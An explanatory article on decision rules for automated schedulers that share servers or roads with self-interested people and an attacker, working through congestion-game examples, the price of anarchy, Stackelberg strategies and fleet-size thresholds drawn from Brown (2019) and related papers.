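# Decision rules for autonomous agents that share a system with self-interested people and an attacker

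## What is the design problem, and who takes part in it?

A bank of servers receives computing jobs from two sources. Automated schedulers place some jobs according to a rule an engineer wrote. People place the rest, each choosing the server that will finish their own job soonest. An attacker then slows one server, say by flooding it with bogus requests. The schedulers and the people both respond, and everyone's delay depends on their combined responses, but the engineer controls only the schedulers.

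The engineer's task is to choose a decision rule, the fixed recipe by which an autonomous agent turns what it observes into an action. A good rule has to respond to the attack and allow for how people will react to that response. The same task arises on roads that self-driving cars share with human drivers, and in networks where software agents work alongside ordinary users. The theory comes mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, with additions from computer security and control engineering. *Designing for Emergent Security in Heterogeneous Human-Machine teams* (Brown, 2019) uses the server case to combine all the parts of the problem. The case is a convenient starting point because readers can work out its main quantities by hand.

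### The agents, the people and the attacker

The designer wants a low social cost, which in Brown's model is the average delay over all jobs. The designer cannot give people orders, repair the damaged server or, in the basic version of the problem, charge anyone a fee, and so can only choose the rule that the agents follow. Brown's schedulers each handle some of the jobs, see the delay on every server, and place their own jobs to minimize the average delay over all jobs, given what everyone else is doing. They send each other no messages, so any coordination comes from their shared objective. The machine share is the fraction of all jobs that the designer's agents handle between them, and much depends on its size.

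*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists what a party in control of part of an interaction can change: what the others observe, who moves first, the rules that set the payoffs, and how the participants divide the proceeds. A designer who can write only the agents' rule can do little beyond moving first, by setting the rule before the attacker strikes and before anyone reacts. Moving first is an advantage over people, whose reactions the designer can anticipate, but a weakness against an attacker who has time to study the rule.

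The people are self-interested. The field calls them "selfish", but doesn't mean this as a criticism. They send their jobs to the fastest server, much as shoppers join the shortest queue. Brown assumes that each person's job is so small that moving it doesn't noticeably change any server's delay, and that people see the current delays, including the effect of the attack. The second assumption is generous about how much people know. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) gives them less information. In one version of its model, people don't know that an attacker exists. In another, they know how many malicious participants there are but not where they are, and each person plans for their own worst case.

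Unlike a very selfish user, the attacker wants the social cost to be high and will accept losses to raise it. A fee or a reward can redirect a selfish user, but Moscibroda and colleagues point out that malicious players do not respond to incentives. They leave the attackers' own losses out of the social cost, since otherwise an attacker could raise it by harming itself. In Brown's model, the attacker picks one server and a strength α, and every job on that server then takes α longer.

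### How an attack does harm

Suppose two identical servers share two units of jobs, and each job's delay equals the load on its server. With no attack, the jobs split evenly and each has a delay of 1. The attacker then adds 1 to every delay on one server. If no jobs move, half have a delay of 2 and half have a delay of 1, for an average of 1.5. The increase of 0.5 in the average is direct harm, which is the added delay for jobs that stay on the attacked server.

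But people do move. Jobs leave the attacked server until the two delays match, which happens with half a unit there (a delay of 0.5 + 1) and one and a half units on the other server. Everyone now waits 1.5. The average is the same as when nobody moved, but people on the untouched server wait 50% longer than before because of the jobs that moved there. This is indirect harm, in which people's reactions spread the damage to places the attack never reached.

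Some people should leave the attacked server, but too many do. The best possible split puts 0.75 units on that server and 1.25 on the other, for an average of 1.4375. The attack adds 0.5 to the average when everyone reacts selfishly, and a decision rule can recover at most 0.0625 of that through better scheduling. The rest is due to the slower server.

Slowing a server is the only kind of attack in Brown's model, but an attacker can also join the system as a participant. Moscibroda and colleagues study a network in which each computer's owner either installs anti-virus software, at a cost of 1, or leaves the computer unprotected. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads through every unprotected neighbour. Suppose there are 100 computers and an infection costs its victim 20. A computer in an unprotected cluster of four has an expected loss of 20 × 4/100 = 0.8, which is less than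 the cost of the software, so its owner doesn't install it. Now suppose a malicious participant sits between two such clusters and falsely claims to have installed the software. The two clusters and the malicious participant's computer actually form one cluster of nine. Each member's expected loss is therefore 1.8, and the eight owners who believed the claim would have done better to install the software.

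An attacker can also enter the system by taking over agents that the designer built. *MaMa* (2026) poses this version of the problem for software agents that run on language models. The designer is itself a language model, which writes the instructions for a team of agents. Its prompt includes a warning that an adversary will take over some of the agents.

The remaining kind of attack corrupts information or communication and need not touch any resource. Brown mentions "social engineering", meaning the manipulation of users into doing something harmful, as a way to lower the quality of service indirectly. Suppose the attacker leaves the two identical servers alone but spreads a convincing rumour that one of them has slowed by 1. People who believe it split as they would under the real attack, with half a unit on the supposedly slow server and one and a half on the other. The true delays are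 0.5 and 1.5, so the average job waits 1.25 when it could have waited 1. All of this harm is indirect, and it lasts only while people trust the rumour over the delays they experience, so such an attack works best where users cannot easily check. Machines can be deceived in the same way, through false sensor readings or forged messages between agents. The kinds of attack also overlap. The false claim about anti-virus software, for example, came from a participant and worked by corrupting what the neighbours knew.

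### The basic concepts on two servers

Brown's model is a congestion game, in which people choose among resources that become slower as more people use them. The economist Robert Rosenthal began the formal study of such games in 1973, but the standard first example goes back to Arthur Pigou in 1920. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) presents it with two roads, and it works equally well with two servers that share one unit of jobs. The steady server has a delay of 1 however many jobs it receives. The variable server has a delay equal to its load x, so a job there waits 1/4 when a quarter of the jobs are there and 1 when all of them are.

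Selfish users all end up on the variable server. While its load is below 1, it is faster, so anyone still on the steady server gains by switching. Once everyone has switched, both servers have a delay of 1. This state is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by switching alone. Its social cost is 1, the same as if the variable server did not exist.

A planner who could place every job would do better. With x on the variable server the average delay is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1/2:

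| Jobs on the variable server | Delay there | Marginal cost there | Average delay, all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 13/16 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/2 | 13/16 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The marginal cost of a job is the delay it suffers plus the extra delay it causes to others. For a server with delay c(x) at load x, this is c(x) + x·c′(x), where c′(x) is the rate at which delay grows with load. The marginal cost on the variable server is therefore x + x = 2x. On the steady server, an extra job slows nobody, so the marginal cost is 1. A selfish user compares x with 1 and always chooses the variable server, while someone who cared about total delay would compare 2x with 1 and stop choosing it once half the jobs were there. Roughgarden gives the general result that, under mild conditions on the delays, the best placement of jobs is exactly the equilibrium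 that selfish users would reach if marginal costs replaced their delays. This is why designers often program an altruistic agent, which chooses by marginal cost.

The price of anarchy measures how much selfishness raises the social cost. It is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost, here 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. The ratio is never higher than 4/3 in networks with straight-line delays and very small users, but steeper delay curves can raise it without limit. When single participants are large enough to affect delays by themselves, equilibria can differ in cost, so it matters that the definition uses the worst one. Roughgarden describes a network with four such players that has one equilibrium with a total cost of 4 and another with a total cost of 10.

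Now suppose that the designer's agents handle half the jobs. The designer can act as a Stackelberg leader, a player who commits first, knowing how the others will respond. The agents send all their jobs to the steady server. The people see a delay of at most 1/2 on the variable server and all go there, so its load is 1/2 and the average delay is 3/4. This is the optimum, and the designer has reached it without directing the people. However, the agents' jobs wait 1 and the people's jobs wait 1/2, so whoever owns the agents' jobs gets slower service so that everyone else's can be faster.

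### Why the obvious rules are not enough

A designer who knew the best split but didn't consider the people might have the agents copy it by sending half of their jobs to each server. This rule would be optimal if everyone followed it, but the people all choose the variable server. That server's load rises to 3/4, and the average delay is 13/16 when it could have been 3/4.

People can also undo the agents' work completely. Suppose the same two servers receive twice as many jobs, two units in total, and the agents still handle half a unit. Selfish users fill the variable server up to a load of 1 and put the rest of their jobs on the steady one. If the agents move their jobs off the variable server to relieve it, people on the steady server switch over until the load returns to 1. The average delay stays at 1, although a planner in charge of every job could bring it down to 0.875. No placement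 of the agents' half unit changes this, because people always have enough jobs to bring the variable server's load back to 1.

Improving the system itself does not remove the difficulty either. In Braess's paradox, which Roughgarden also covers, one unit of traffic splits evenly between two routes, each with a delay of 1 plus its own load, so every trip takes 3/2. Engineers then add a link with no delay between the midpoints of the two routes. The path through the new link is never slower for a driver than the old routes, so everybody takes it, and every trip now takes 2.

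After examples like these, a designer may decide to trust nobody and plan for the worst that the people could do. In the example with one unit of jobs, half of it handled by the agents, sending all the agents' jobs to the steady server now seems too risky. If the people went there as well, the variable server would stand idle and the average delay would be 1. The safest plan is to send a quarter of a unit to each server, which guarantees an average delay of no more than 13/16 whatever the people do. But the people only want to finish early, so they all use the variable server as before, and the average delay is 13/16. This is 1/16 more than if the agents had sent all their jobs to the steady server. The precaution was unnecessary because self-interested people would not queue at a slow server while a fast one is empty.

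Designers of distributed computer systems met the same problem when working on security. They had long built protocols to withstand Byzantine participants, which may deviate from the rules in any way, but these protocols work only while the number of deviating machines stays under a fixed bound. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) points out that such a bound makes no sense when everyone can gain by deviating. In one of its examples, 30 co-workers store backups on each other's home computers. The paper's protocols can tolerate up to (n − 2)/3 Byzantine machines among n, or 9 of the 30, but all 30 might count as Byzantine if the term included every owner who shirked a little to save disk space. Assuming that everyone is merely selfish is no safer, since a single broken or hostile machine may be enough to disrupt a system that relies on that assumption.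 The decision rule therefore has to be based on a prediction of what self-interested people will do and also withstand an attacker, often without any way to tell them apart.

### Origins

Researchers first studied how to lead selfish users without considering an attacker. In 1997 Korilis, Lazar and Orda studied a network manager who routes part of the traffic to bring about the best outcome for the whole system, and in 2001 Roughgarden applied the idea to scheduling jobs on machines. The economist Kfir Eliaz asked how a planner can design rules that still work when some players are faulty and the planner knows neither how many nor which ones. Aiyer and colleagues brought malicious and self-interested participants into one model of a computer protocol in 2005, and a year later Moscibroda and colleagues set out to measure how much worse malicious players make a system that is already selfish.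 Neither of these two papers had a designer with a fleet of agents to steer the selfish participants. Brown added one in 2019, in what the paper calls an initial study, and named the goal emergent security, meaning that agents and people who never coordinate should still respond well to every attack. Security is "strong" if their joint response is always the best possible and "weak" if it is never worse than ignoring the attack. Which of the two a system achieves depends heavily on which servers the machines may use.

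## Can machine schedulers protect a shared system from an attack?

In Brown's model, machine schedulers can protect a shared system if they are allowed to use the server under attack. When delays grow in proportion to load, a fairly small share of machine-run jobs is enough to produce the best possible response, even though the machines never communicate. If the machines can't use the attacked server, they can run most of the jobs and still make no difference.

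### The full model

Brown's system has n servers and n units of jobs, so the average load is one unit per server. Server i has a delay τᵢ(xᵢ) that depends only on its own load xᵢ. Delays never fall as load rises, each extra job slows a server at least as much as the job before it, and all servers are equally fast when empty. The social cost is the average delay over all jobs:

C = [x₁τ₁(x₁) + x₂τ₂(x₂) + … + xₙτₙ(xₙ)] / n

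The attacked server takes the label 1. If no jobs move, an attack of strength α raises the social cost by αx₁/n.

Any number of machine schedulers together place r of the n units of jobs, so the machine share is r/n, and people place the remaining n − r units. Brown looks for a team equilibrium. In this state, each machine scheduler has placed its jobs to minimize the average delay over all jobs, given where the other jobs are, and each person's job is on a server with the shortest delay, including any delay from the attack. Standard results on congestion games guarantee that at least one team equilibrium exists.

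Strong emergent security requires every team equilibrium to be as good as the placement that a planner in charge of every job would choose after seeing the attack. Weak emergent security only requires every team equilibrium to be no worse than an unresponsive schedule, which is the best placement for the system when there is no attack and doesn't change when an attack comes.

A system can fail even the weaker standard. Suppose two identical servers share two units of jobs, each server's delay is the square of its load, and the attack adds 1 to the delay on one of them. If nobody reacts, each server keeps one unit, the delays are 2 and 1, and the average is 1.5. Selfish people move their jobs until the two delays match, which leaves 0.75 units on the attacked server and 1.25 on the other. Everybody then waits 1.5625, which is longer than the average if they had all ignored the attack.

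### Why more machine control never hurts

Brown's most general theorem covers all delays that fit the assumptions above, as long as every machine and every person can use every server. Under those conditions, raising the machine share never increases the average delay, whatever the attack. The system also has strong emergent security once the machine share passes a threshold, which is always below 100%.

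The proof treats the machines as drivers who pay tolls. A marginal-cost toll charges each driver for the delay they cause to others, so drivers who mind the toll as much as the delay compare roads by marginal cost. A machine that minimizes the average delay over all jobs makes the same comparison, because moving a small job between two servers changes the total delay by the difference in their marginal costs. The people correspond to drivers who look only at delay. A team equilibrium is therefore the same as an equilibrium on parallel toll roads where some drivers mind the tolls and others ignore them.

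*Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) fully analyzes such roads. In equilibrium, drivers who ignore tolls use roads with equal or shorter delays and equal or higher marginal costs than the roads used by drivers who respond to tolls. If a driver who responds to tolls starts ignoring them, any resulting shift of traffic is from roads with a lower marginal cost to roads with a higher one, so the total delay rises or stays the same. The same reasoning applies to servers, where machines correspond to the drivers who respond to tolls and people to those who ignore them. Giving a person's job to a machine therefore never raises the average delay.

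The threshold is below 100% because a few self-interested people do no damage. Some servers are faster than others in the planner's placement, and self-interested people will choose the fastest ones. This is harmless if the planner would have put at least that many jobs there, since the machines can place the remaining jobs to match the planner's placement. The fastest servers always carry some jobs in that placement. If one of them were empty, adding a job to it would slow nobody else, so the planner would move jobs there. The system can therefore always tolerate some self-interested people, but the theorem doesn't show how many.

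The number of machine schedulers makes no difference, because they all minimize the same quantity. Similarly, *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) proves that on roads with convex travel times, a central controller that routes a whole fleet reaches the same equilibria as vehicles that each minimize everyone's total travel time on their own. An attacker therefore gains nothing by cutting communication between the machines, though each machine still needs accurate readings of the delays.

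The guarantee is less certain to hold when a job has to pass through several resources in turn. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) extends it to networks built by joining links end to end or side by side. The proof requires that everyone can use every path and that no part of the network behaves like the network in Braess's paradox.

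### How many machines are enough

Brown gets exact numbers by assuming that each server's delay equals its load. Without an attack, the best placement is one unit per server, and the average delay is 1. After an attack on server 1, the other servers are still identical, and people and machines both keep them level. A person would leave the busier of two such servers, and so would a machine. The whole state of the system therefore comes down to one number, the load x on the attacked server. Each of the others carries (n − x)/(n − 1), and the average delay is

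C(x) = [x(x + α) + (n − x)²/(n − 1)] / n

The planner makes marginal costs equal, so that 2x + α = 2(n − x)/(n − 1). Selfish people make delays equal, so that x + α = (n − x)/(n − 1). Solving each equation for x gives

- planner: x = 1 − α(n − 1)/(2n)
- selfish people: x = 1 − α(n − 1)/n

People therefore move exactly twice as many jobs off the attacked server as they should. The average delay is a parabola in x with its minimum at the planner's load, so moving this many jobs gives the same average delay as moving none. That average is 1 + α/n, which is why it was 1.5 in the earlier two-server example whether or not people reacted.

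Machines correct the overshoot by taking over the attacked server. In the planner's placement, that server is slower than the others by α/2, so no selfish person will use it. All the jobs on it have to be machine-run, and the machines therefore need at least 1 − α(n − 1)/(2n) units to reach the optimum. For two servers and α = 1, this is 0.75 of the two units:

| Units run by machines | Machine share | Load on attacked server | Load on other server | Average delay |
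|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | up to 25% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.46 |
| 0.7 | 35% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.44 |
| 0.75 or more | 37.5% or more | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.4375 |

The machines achieve nothing in the first row because people cancel out whatever the machines do, as happened earlier with the steady and variable servers. The last person leaves the attacked server only when the machines have more than 0.5 units to place on it, and from then on each extra machine-run job raises its load. With 0.6 units, the attacked server has a delay of 1.6 and the other has 1.4, so people stay away from the attacked one. The marginal costs are 2.2 and 2.8, so moving more jobs to the attacked server would help, but the machines have none left to move. Predicting how people will react would not help either, since no placement of 0.6 units would lead a person to join the slower server.

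The number of machines needed is highest for the weakest attacks. At α = 0.2, the planner would leave 0.95 units on the attacked server, and machines would have to run all of them. But this would lower the average delay only from 1.1 to 1.0975. To respond optimally to attacks of every strength, machines need to run one full unit, which is 1/n of the jobs (50% with two servers and 10% with ten). For comparison, *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents* (2017) reports that the best traffic flow in several large, realistic road networks, with no attacker, required 13% to 54% of drivers to follow instructions.

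In this linear case, weak emergent security holds at any machine share, because selfish people never do worse than the unresponsive schedule. In the earlier example with squared loads, where delays rise more steeply, machines must run about 0.83 of a unit, out of two, just to bring the average back to the 1.5 it would be if everyone ignored the attack. They need about 0.92 of a unit to reach the best possible average of 1.479.

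### Stronger attacks and other kinds of slowdown

As α grows, the planner leaves fewer jobs on the attacked server, and at α = 2n/(n − 1) the last one goes. From that point the attacker cannot do any more harm. The lowest possible average delay is therefore

- 1 + α/n − α²(n − 1)/(4n²) when α is at most 2n/(n − 1)
- n/(n − 1) when α is larger

Brown mistakenly writes this as the smaller of the two expressions. The first expression is never larger than the second, so the formula always gives the first, which is too low for strong attacks. With two servers and α = 8, it gives an average delay of 1, the same as with no attack, because it uses a load of minus one unit on the attacked server. The correct value is 2, because all the jobs have moved to the other server.

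Selfish people abandon the attacked server sooner, at an attack strength of α = n/(n − 1), where n is the number of servers. With two servers, an attacker facing only people can do the maximum damage with a strength of 2, but needs a strength of 4 when enough machines are present. If stronger attacks take more resources to mount, this doubling may be the machines' most useful effect, because they reduce delay only modestly. They reduce the average delay most at the strength where people on their own would just have abandoned the server. The reduction there is a fraction 1/(4n), or 12.5% with two servers (from 2 to 1.75) and 2.5% with ten. Against very strong attacks, the protection comes from people's willingness to leave. At α = 10 with two servers, the average delay is 6 under the unresponsive schedule and 2 with selfish people and no machines.

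These results also depend on the kind of slowdown. Brown has the attack add a fixed amount to every job's delay, and says in a footnote that this is for simplicity. If the attack on one of two servers instead doubles its delay, from x to 2x, selfish people put two thirds of a unit on it and four thirds on the other server, and everyone waits 4/3. A planner would choose the same loads. Yi and Wei prove the general result for delays of the form kxᵖ + b, where the power p is the same on every link. If all routes are equally fast when empty, selfish travellers and altruistic machines rank them in the same order, so the machines make no difference.

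Machine schedulers can help again if the example changes slightly. Suppose each server also has a fixed processing time of 1, so that its delay is 1 + x, and the attack doubles the whole delay to 2 + 2x. The attacked server is now slower even when empty. Selfish people leave a third of a unit there and wait 2.667 on average, while the planner would leave half a unit there, for an average of 2.625. Before relying on machine schedulers, an engineer would therefore want to know whether the likely attacks slow down even an empty server or only a busy one.

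### When the attacked server is closed to the machines

Brown then drops the assumption that every scheduler can use every server. The example has n servers, where n is at least three, and each server's delay equals its load. People run one unit of jobs and can use only servers 1 and 2. Machines run the other n − 1 units and can use every server except server 1, which is under attack. With three servers, machines run two thirds of all the jobs. The planner's best placement would still be possible under these access rules if people cooperated.

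They don't, and the machines have no effect at all. With α = 1, people move from server 1 to server 2 until the two delays match. The machines keep servers 2 and 3 level, which is the best they can do given where people have gone. The resulting loads are the same as if all the jobs were selfish and could go anywhere:

| Three servers, α = 1 | Load on server 1 (attacked) | Load on server 2 | Load on server 3 | Average delay |
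|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.333 |
| Team equilibrium | 0.333 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| Machines lead and people follow | 0.417 | 1.417 | 1.167 | 1.319 |
| Planner | 0.667 | 1.167 | 1.167 | 1.278 |

If the machines had access to every server, they could have reached the planner's average of 1.278 by running two thirds of a unit, or 22% of all jobs. Here server 1 is closed to them, and they gain nothing despite running 67%. After an attack, too few jobs stay on the attacked server. The machines can correct this only by putting their own jobs there, so when they can't use server 1, its load depends entirely on the people.

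The machines can still try to influence where people place their jobs. Brown considers a single machine scheduler that acts as a Stackelberg leader, meaning it places its jobs before the people place theirs. In the team equilibrium, machines put 0.667 units on server 2. The leader raises this to 0.833, which slows server 2, so some people stay on server 1. The average delay falls to 1.319, but the people's delay rises from 1.333 to 1.417.

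Crowding server 2 works poorly because people respond to the difference between two delays. Each job the leader adds to server 2 moves only half a job to server 1, because server 1 gets slower as people return to it. The leader places its own jobs exactly where the planner would, with 0.833 units on server 2 and 1.167 on server 3. All of the remaining loss comes from the people, who keep 0.417 units on the attacked server when the planner would keep 0.667 there. In this example, the leader recovers a quarter of the gap between the team equilibrium and the optimum. With more servers, the fraction rises but always stays below half.

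Against stronger attacks the leader does best to give up. With three servers, this happens when α reaches about 1.61. Just below that strength the leader keeps 0.73 units on server 2 to discourage people from moving there, and just above it the leader cuts this to 0.5 and lets everyone abandon server 1. The average delay is then 1.5, as in the team equilibrium. (Brown's formula for the leader's average again takes the smaller of two expressions, and again gives values that are too low for extreme attacks, though with three servers this happens only when α is above 22.)

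An attacker who knows the access rules will choose the server that machines cannot reach. In the same three-server system, an attack of strength 1 on that server, server 1, produces an average delay of 1.333. The same attack on server 2 or server 3 produces an average delay of only 1.292. All the people then use server 1, and the machines divide their jobs optimally between the other two servers. Brown's example is therefore also the worst case for this system.

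The designer doesn't have to give every machine full access. If a third of the machine-run jobs in the example could use server 1, they would fill it to the planner's load of 0.667, all the people would move to server 2, and the average delay would be the optimal 1.278. So for each server that an attacker might choose, the designer only needs to let some machines use it, provided they run enough jobs to displace the people there.

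Restricted access makes machines useless but not harmful in Brown's example. However, Hill and Brown cite earlier work showing that, in more complicated series-parallel networks, altruistic agents can do unlimited harm when they and the selfish users have different sets of paths.

### What the model leaves out

Brown's attacker strikes one server with a fixed strength that everyone can see in the delays. Limiting the attack to one server helps the defenders because they can send jobs to a server that isn't under attack. Suppose instead that the attacker splits a total strength of 1 evenly between two servers, adding 0.5 to each delay. The average delay is then 1.5, and no scheduler can reduce it, since both servers are equally slow. The same strength on one server would lead to an average delay of 1.4375 against a well-designed fleet. The difference is much larger for strong attacks. A total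 strength of 8 produces an average delay of 5 when split evenly, but only 2 when it all falls on one server.

A team equilibrium also describes a system that has settled down, so it doesn't cover the period when people are still moving, or an attacker who changes targets before they finish. *Cost-aware Defense for Parallel Server Systems against Reliability and Security Failures* (Xie, Wang and Jin, 2023) studies a system that changes over time. Jobs arrive at random and wait in queues, and an operator sends each one to the shortest queue. An attacker can pay to try to divert a job to the longest queue, and the operator can pay to protect it. In equilibrium, what each side does depends on how uneven the queues are. When they are nearly even, the attacker gains little from diverting a job, so neither side acts. When they are moderately uneven, the attacker diverts jobs and the operator doesn't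 protect them. When they are very uneven, each side decides at random whether to act.

Brown's attacker needs no resources to attack, and so has no reason to hold back. When attacking and defending both use resources, the designer may instead do better to tolerate minor attacks than to protect the system constantly. But Xie and colleagues leave out self-interested people, so every job in their model goes where the operator sends it unless the attacker or a fault interferes.

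The queue model also allows a failure that cannot happen in Brown's model, where any load produces a finite delay. Xie and colleagues show that random routing faults can make a queue grow without limit even when the servers have enough total capacity. For example, suppose two servers can each finish one job a minute, and 1.5 jobs arrive every minute. If 90% of routing instructions fail, and 90% of the affected jobs go to the same server by default, that server receives more than 1.2 jobs a minute and its queue keeps growing.

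Brown also assumes that no one falsifies the delay readings. An attacker who could do so would mislead both the machines and the people, and the machines' rule contains no check against this. In *Learning-Based Cost-Aware Defense of Parallel Server Systems against Malicious Attacks*, Zhan and Jin (2025) give the example of a false report that a server is blocked, which sends web traffic to one that is already overloaded. They develop an algorithm that learns when the operator should protect a job, given the cost of protection. In simulations, its estimates of equilibrium costs were off by an average of between 4.3% and 8.2%. However, both sides in their game can see the true queues and each other's actions, so the game models only the effect of deception, which is a job in the wrong queue.

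Finally, Brown assumes that people notice and act on every difference in delay, however small. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, relax this by letting people accept any route whose delay is within a factor 1 + ε of the fastest one. On parallel servers used only by such people, the average delay is at most a fraction ε higher than in the exact equilibrium and, for small ε, at most about the same fraction lower. So if people are only slightly imprecise, predictions for parallel servers remain roughly correct.

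Machine scheduling reduces the average delay by only a few percent, so slight imprecision in people's choices can matter as much as the machines do. In the two-server attack with α = 1 and no machines, suppose people tolerate a server that is up to 10% slower. If they use this tolerance to stay on the attacked server, its load can be as high as 0.57 and the average delay as low as 1.469. With perfectly responsive people, machines would have to run 29% of all jobs to achieve the same result. If people instead crowd onto the untouched server even after it has become the slower one, the average delay can reach 1.541, which is worse than if everyone had ignored the attack.

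## When does a fleet that serves the common good help, and when does it backfire?

On parallel servers or roads, a large enough fleet that can use all of them reduces delay whenever there is room for improvement. But even without an attacker, a fleet can increase delay when people can use a road that it can't, or when routes through a network overlap in certain ways.

The result also depends on how the designer uses the fleet. The designer can act as a Stackelberg leader and plan around people's reactions, or make the agents altruistic, in which case each agent takes everyone else's choices as given. A leader who predicts those reactions correctly can always avoid making things worse by putting its jobs where selfish users would have put them, but altruistic agents have no such guarantee.

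### Two strategies for a leader

Roughgarden's work on scheduling includes two simple leader strategies. Both begin with the planner's placement of all the jobs, including the people's.

- **Scale** sends the same fraction of the planned load to every server. If the fleet has half the jobs, it puts half of the planned load on each one.
- **Largest Latency First** ("latency" is another word for delay) ranks the servers by their delay in the planner's placement. The fleet fills the slowest server to its planned load, then the next slowest, and so on until it runs out of jobs.

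Suppose two units of jobs share three servers. The fast server's delay equals its load x, the middle server's delay is x + 1, and a job on the slow server always waits 2. The marginal costs are 2x, 2x + 1 and 2, so the planner puts 1 unit on the fast server and 0.5 on each of the others. The planned delays are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the fleet has one of the two units, the strategies compare as follows:

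| | Load on fast server | Load on middle server | Load on slow server | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone selfish | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Scale | 1.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1.453 |
| Largest Latency First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.375 |
| Planner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.375 |

Scale wastes three quarters of the fleet's jobs on the fast and middle servers. People would have filled those servers anyway, and they change their own choices to offset the fleet's jobs. Largest Latency First uses the fleet only where people would leave too little load. It fills the slow and middle servers, and people then all choose the fast one, as the planner wanted.

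### How good the guarantees are

*Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010) reports two bounds that Roughgarden proved for Largest Latency First on parallel links, where each job uses just one server or road. If the fleet controls a share β of the jobs, the average delay is at most 1/β times the optimum for any delay curves, and at most 4/(3 + β) times the optimum when the curves are straight lines. When everyone is selfish and delay curves can be arbitrarily steep, the ratio has no limit. Under the first bound, a fleet with a tenth of the jobs caps the ratio at 10, and one with half the jobs caps it at 2.

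The 1/β bound has a short proof if the fleet's jobs run out just as a server reaches its planned load. Let L be the shortest delay among the fleet's jobs in the planner's placement. The other servers that the planner uses have planned delays of at most L. The people have exactly as many jobs as the planner would put on those servers, so in equilibrium they wait at most L, while each of the fleet's jobs waits at least L. The people's total delay is therefore at most (1 − β)/β times the fleet's, and the combined delay is at most 1/β times the fleet's. Since the fleet's delay is part of the planner's total, the combined delay is also at most 1/β times the planner's total.

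No strategy can improve on the bound for straight-line delays. Suppose one unit of jobs shares a steady server with a delay of 1 and a variable server with a delay of x/(1 − β). The planner makes the marginal costs equal, so 2x/(1 − β) = 1 and x = (1 − β)/2. The average delay is then

x²/(1 − β) + (1 − x) = (1 − β)/4 + (1 + β)/2 = (3 + β)/4

The people have 1 − β units, just enough to raise the variable server's delay to 1, so the average delay is at least 1 wherever the fleet puts its jobs. The ratio is therefore 4/(3 + β), or 8/7 when the fleet has half the jobs.

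A steeper delay curve gives the worst case for the 1/β bound. If the variable server's delay is (x/(1 − β))ᵖ with p very large, the planner can put nearly 1 − β units there with almost no delay. The planner's average delay then approaches β, while the average with selfish people is still 1.

Largest Latency First isn't always the best strategy. Finding the best one is NP-hard even for parallel links whose delay rises linearly with traffic, so no known method is fast on every large case. *Improved Results for Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies* (Kumar and Marathe, 2001) gives an algorithm that finds a strategy whose average delay is within any chosen margin, say 1%, of the best possible. Its running time grows only moderately with the number of links.

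The algorithm uses the fact that, in the best outcome, all the links that people use have the same delay and all the links that only the fleet uses have the same marginal cost. If these two numbers and the total load on the fleet's own links were known, the only remaining problem would be choosing which links to leave to the people. That is a form of the knapsack problem, which involves picking items to meet a weight limit at the lowest cost. The algorithm tries closely spaced values for the unknown numbers and solves the knapsack problem for each.

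Kumar and Marathe also let the leader rearrange its jobs after people have chosen. Moving twice is never worse than moving once, and is sometimes better. However, people in this version of the game can't respond to the final placement. On a real system they could, so the extra gain would last only until they did.

### The smallest fleet that makes a difference

The 1/β bound applies to a fleet of any size, but a small fleet may achieve nothing. Sharma and Williamson (2009), in *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*, find the exact threshold below which a fleet achieves nothing on parallel links with straight-line delays. The threshold is the smallest amount of selfish traffic on any link that carries less traffic in the selfish equilibrium than in the planner's placement.

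Selfish users leave a link as the fleet arrives, so the fleet can raise the load on an underused link only after it has replaced every selfish user there. It should therefore start with the underused link that has the fewest selfish users. In the three-server example, the slow server is underused and has no selfish users, so the threshold is zero and a fleet of any size helps.

This threshold is why machines needed more than half a unit of jobs to make any difference in the earlier attack of strength 1 on one of two servers. It also explains why the worst case for the straight-line bound is so bad. In that example, the steady server carries β units in the selfish equilibrium, so the fleet is exactly at the threshold, and a slightly larger fleet would start to reduce the delay.

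### Leading traffic through a network

The guarantee does not hold on general road networks. Bonifaci and colleagues prove that, for any machine share below 100%, there are networks where the average delay is arbitrarily many times the optimum, whatever strategy the leader uses.

The construction resembles a main road divided into k stretches, with a group of local drivers beside each one. Local drivers can take their own bypass, which always takes one unit of time, or use the stretch beside them. A stretch takes no time if only through traffic uses it, but its delay rises to one unit as the local group joins. Suppose the fleet controls half of all traffic. Through traffic is a quarter of the total, and the local groups together make up the other three quarters.

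The planner would put all local trips on the bypasses, for an average delay of 0.75. Selfish local drivers take the main road, because their stretch of it never takes longer than the bypass. The fleet can keep at most two thirds of the local trips on the bypasses, so each stretch takes at least 1/3 on average, and a main road with k stretches takes at least k/3. With 90 stretches, through traffic is delayed by at least 30, and the average delay over all traffic is at least 7.5, ten times the planner's.

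On this road, a fleet that spreads itself evenly over the bypasses still cuts the average delay to about 8.1, compared with 23.25 if everyone were selfish. But the designer can no longer promise a result from the machine share alone, without knowing the network.

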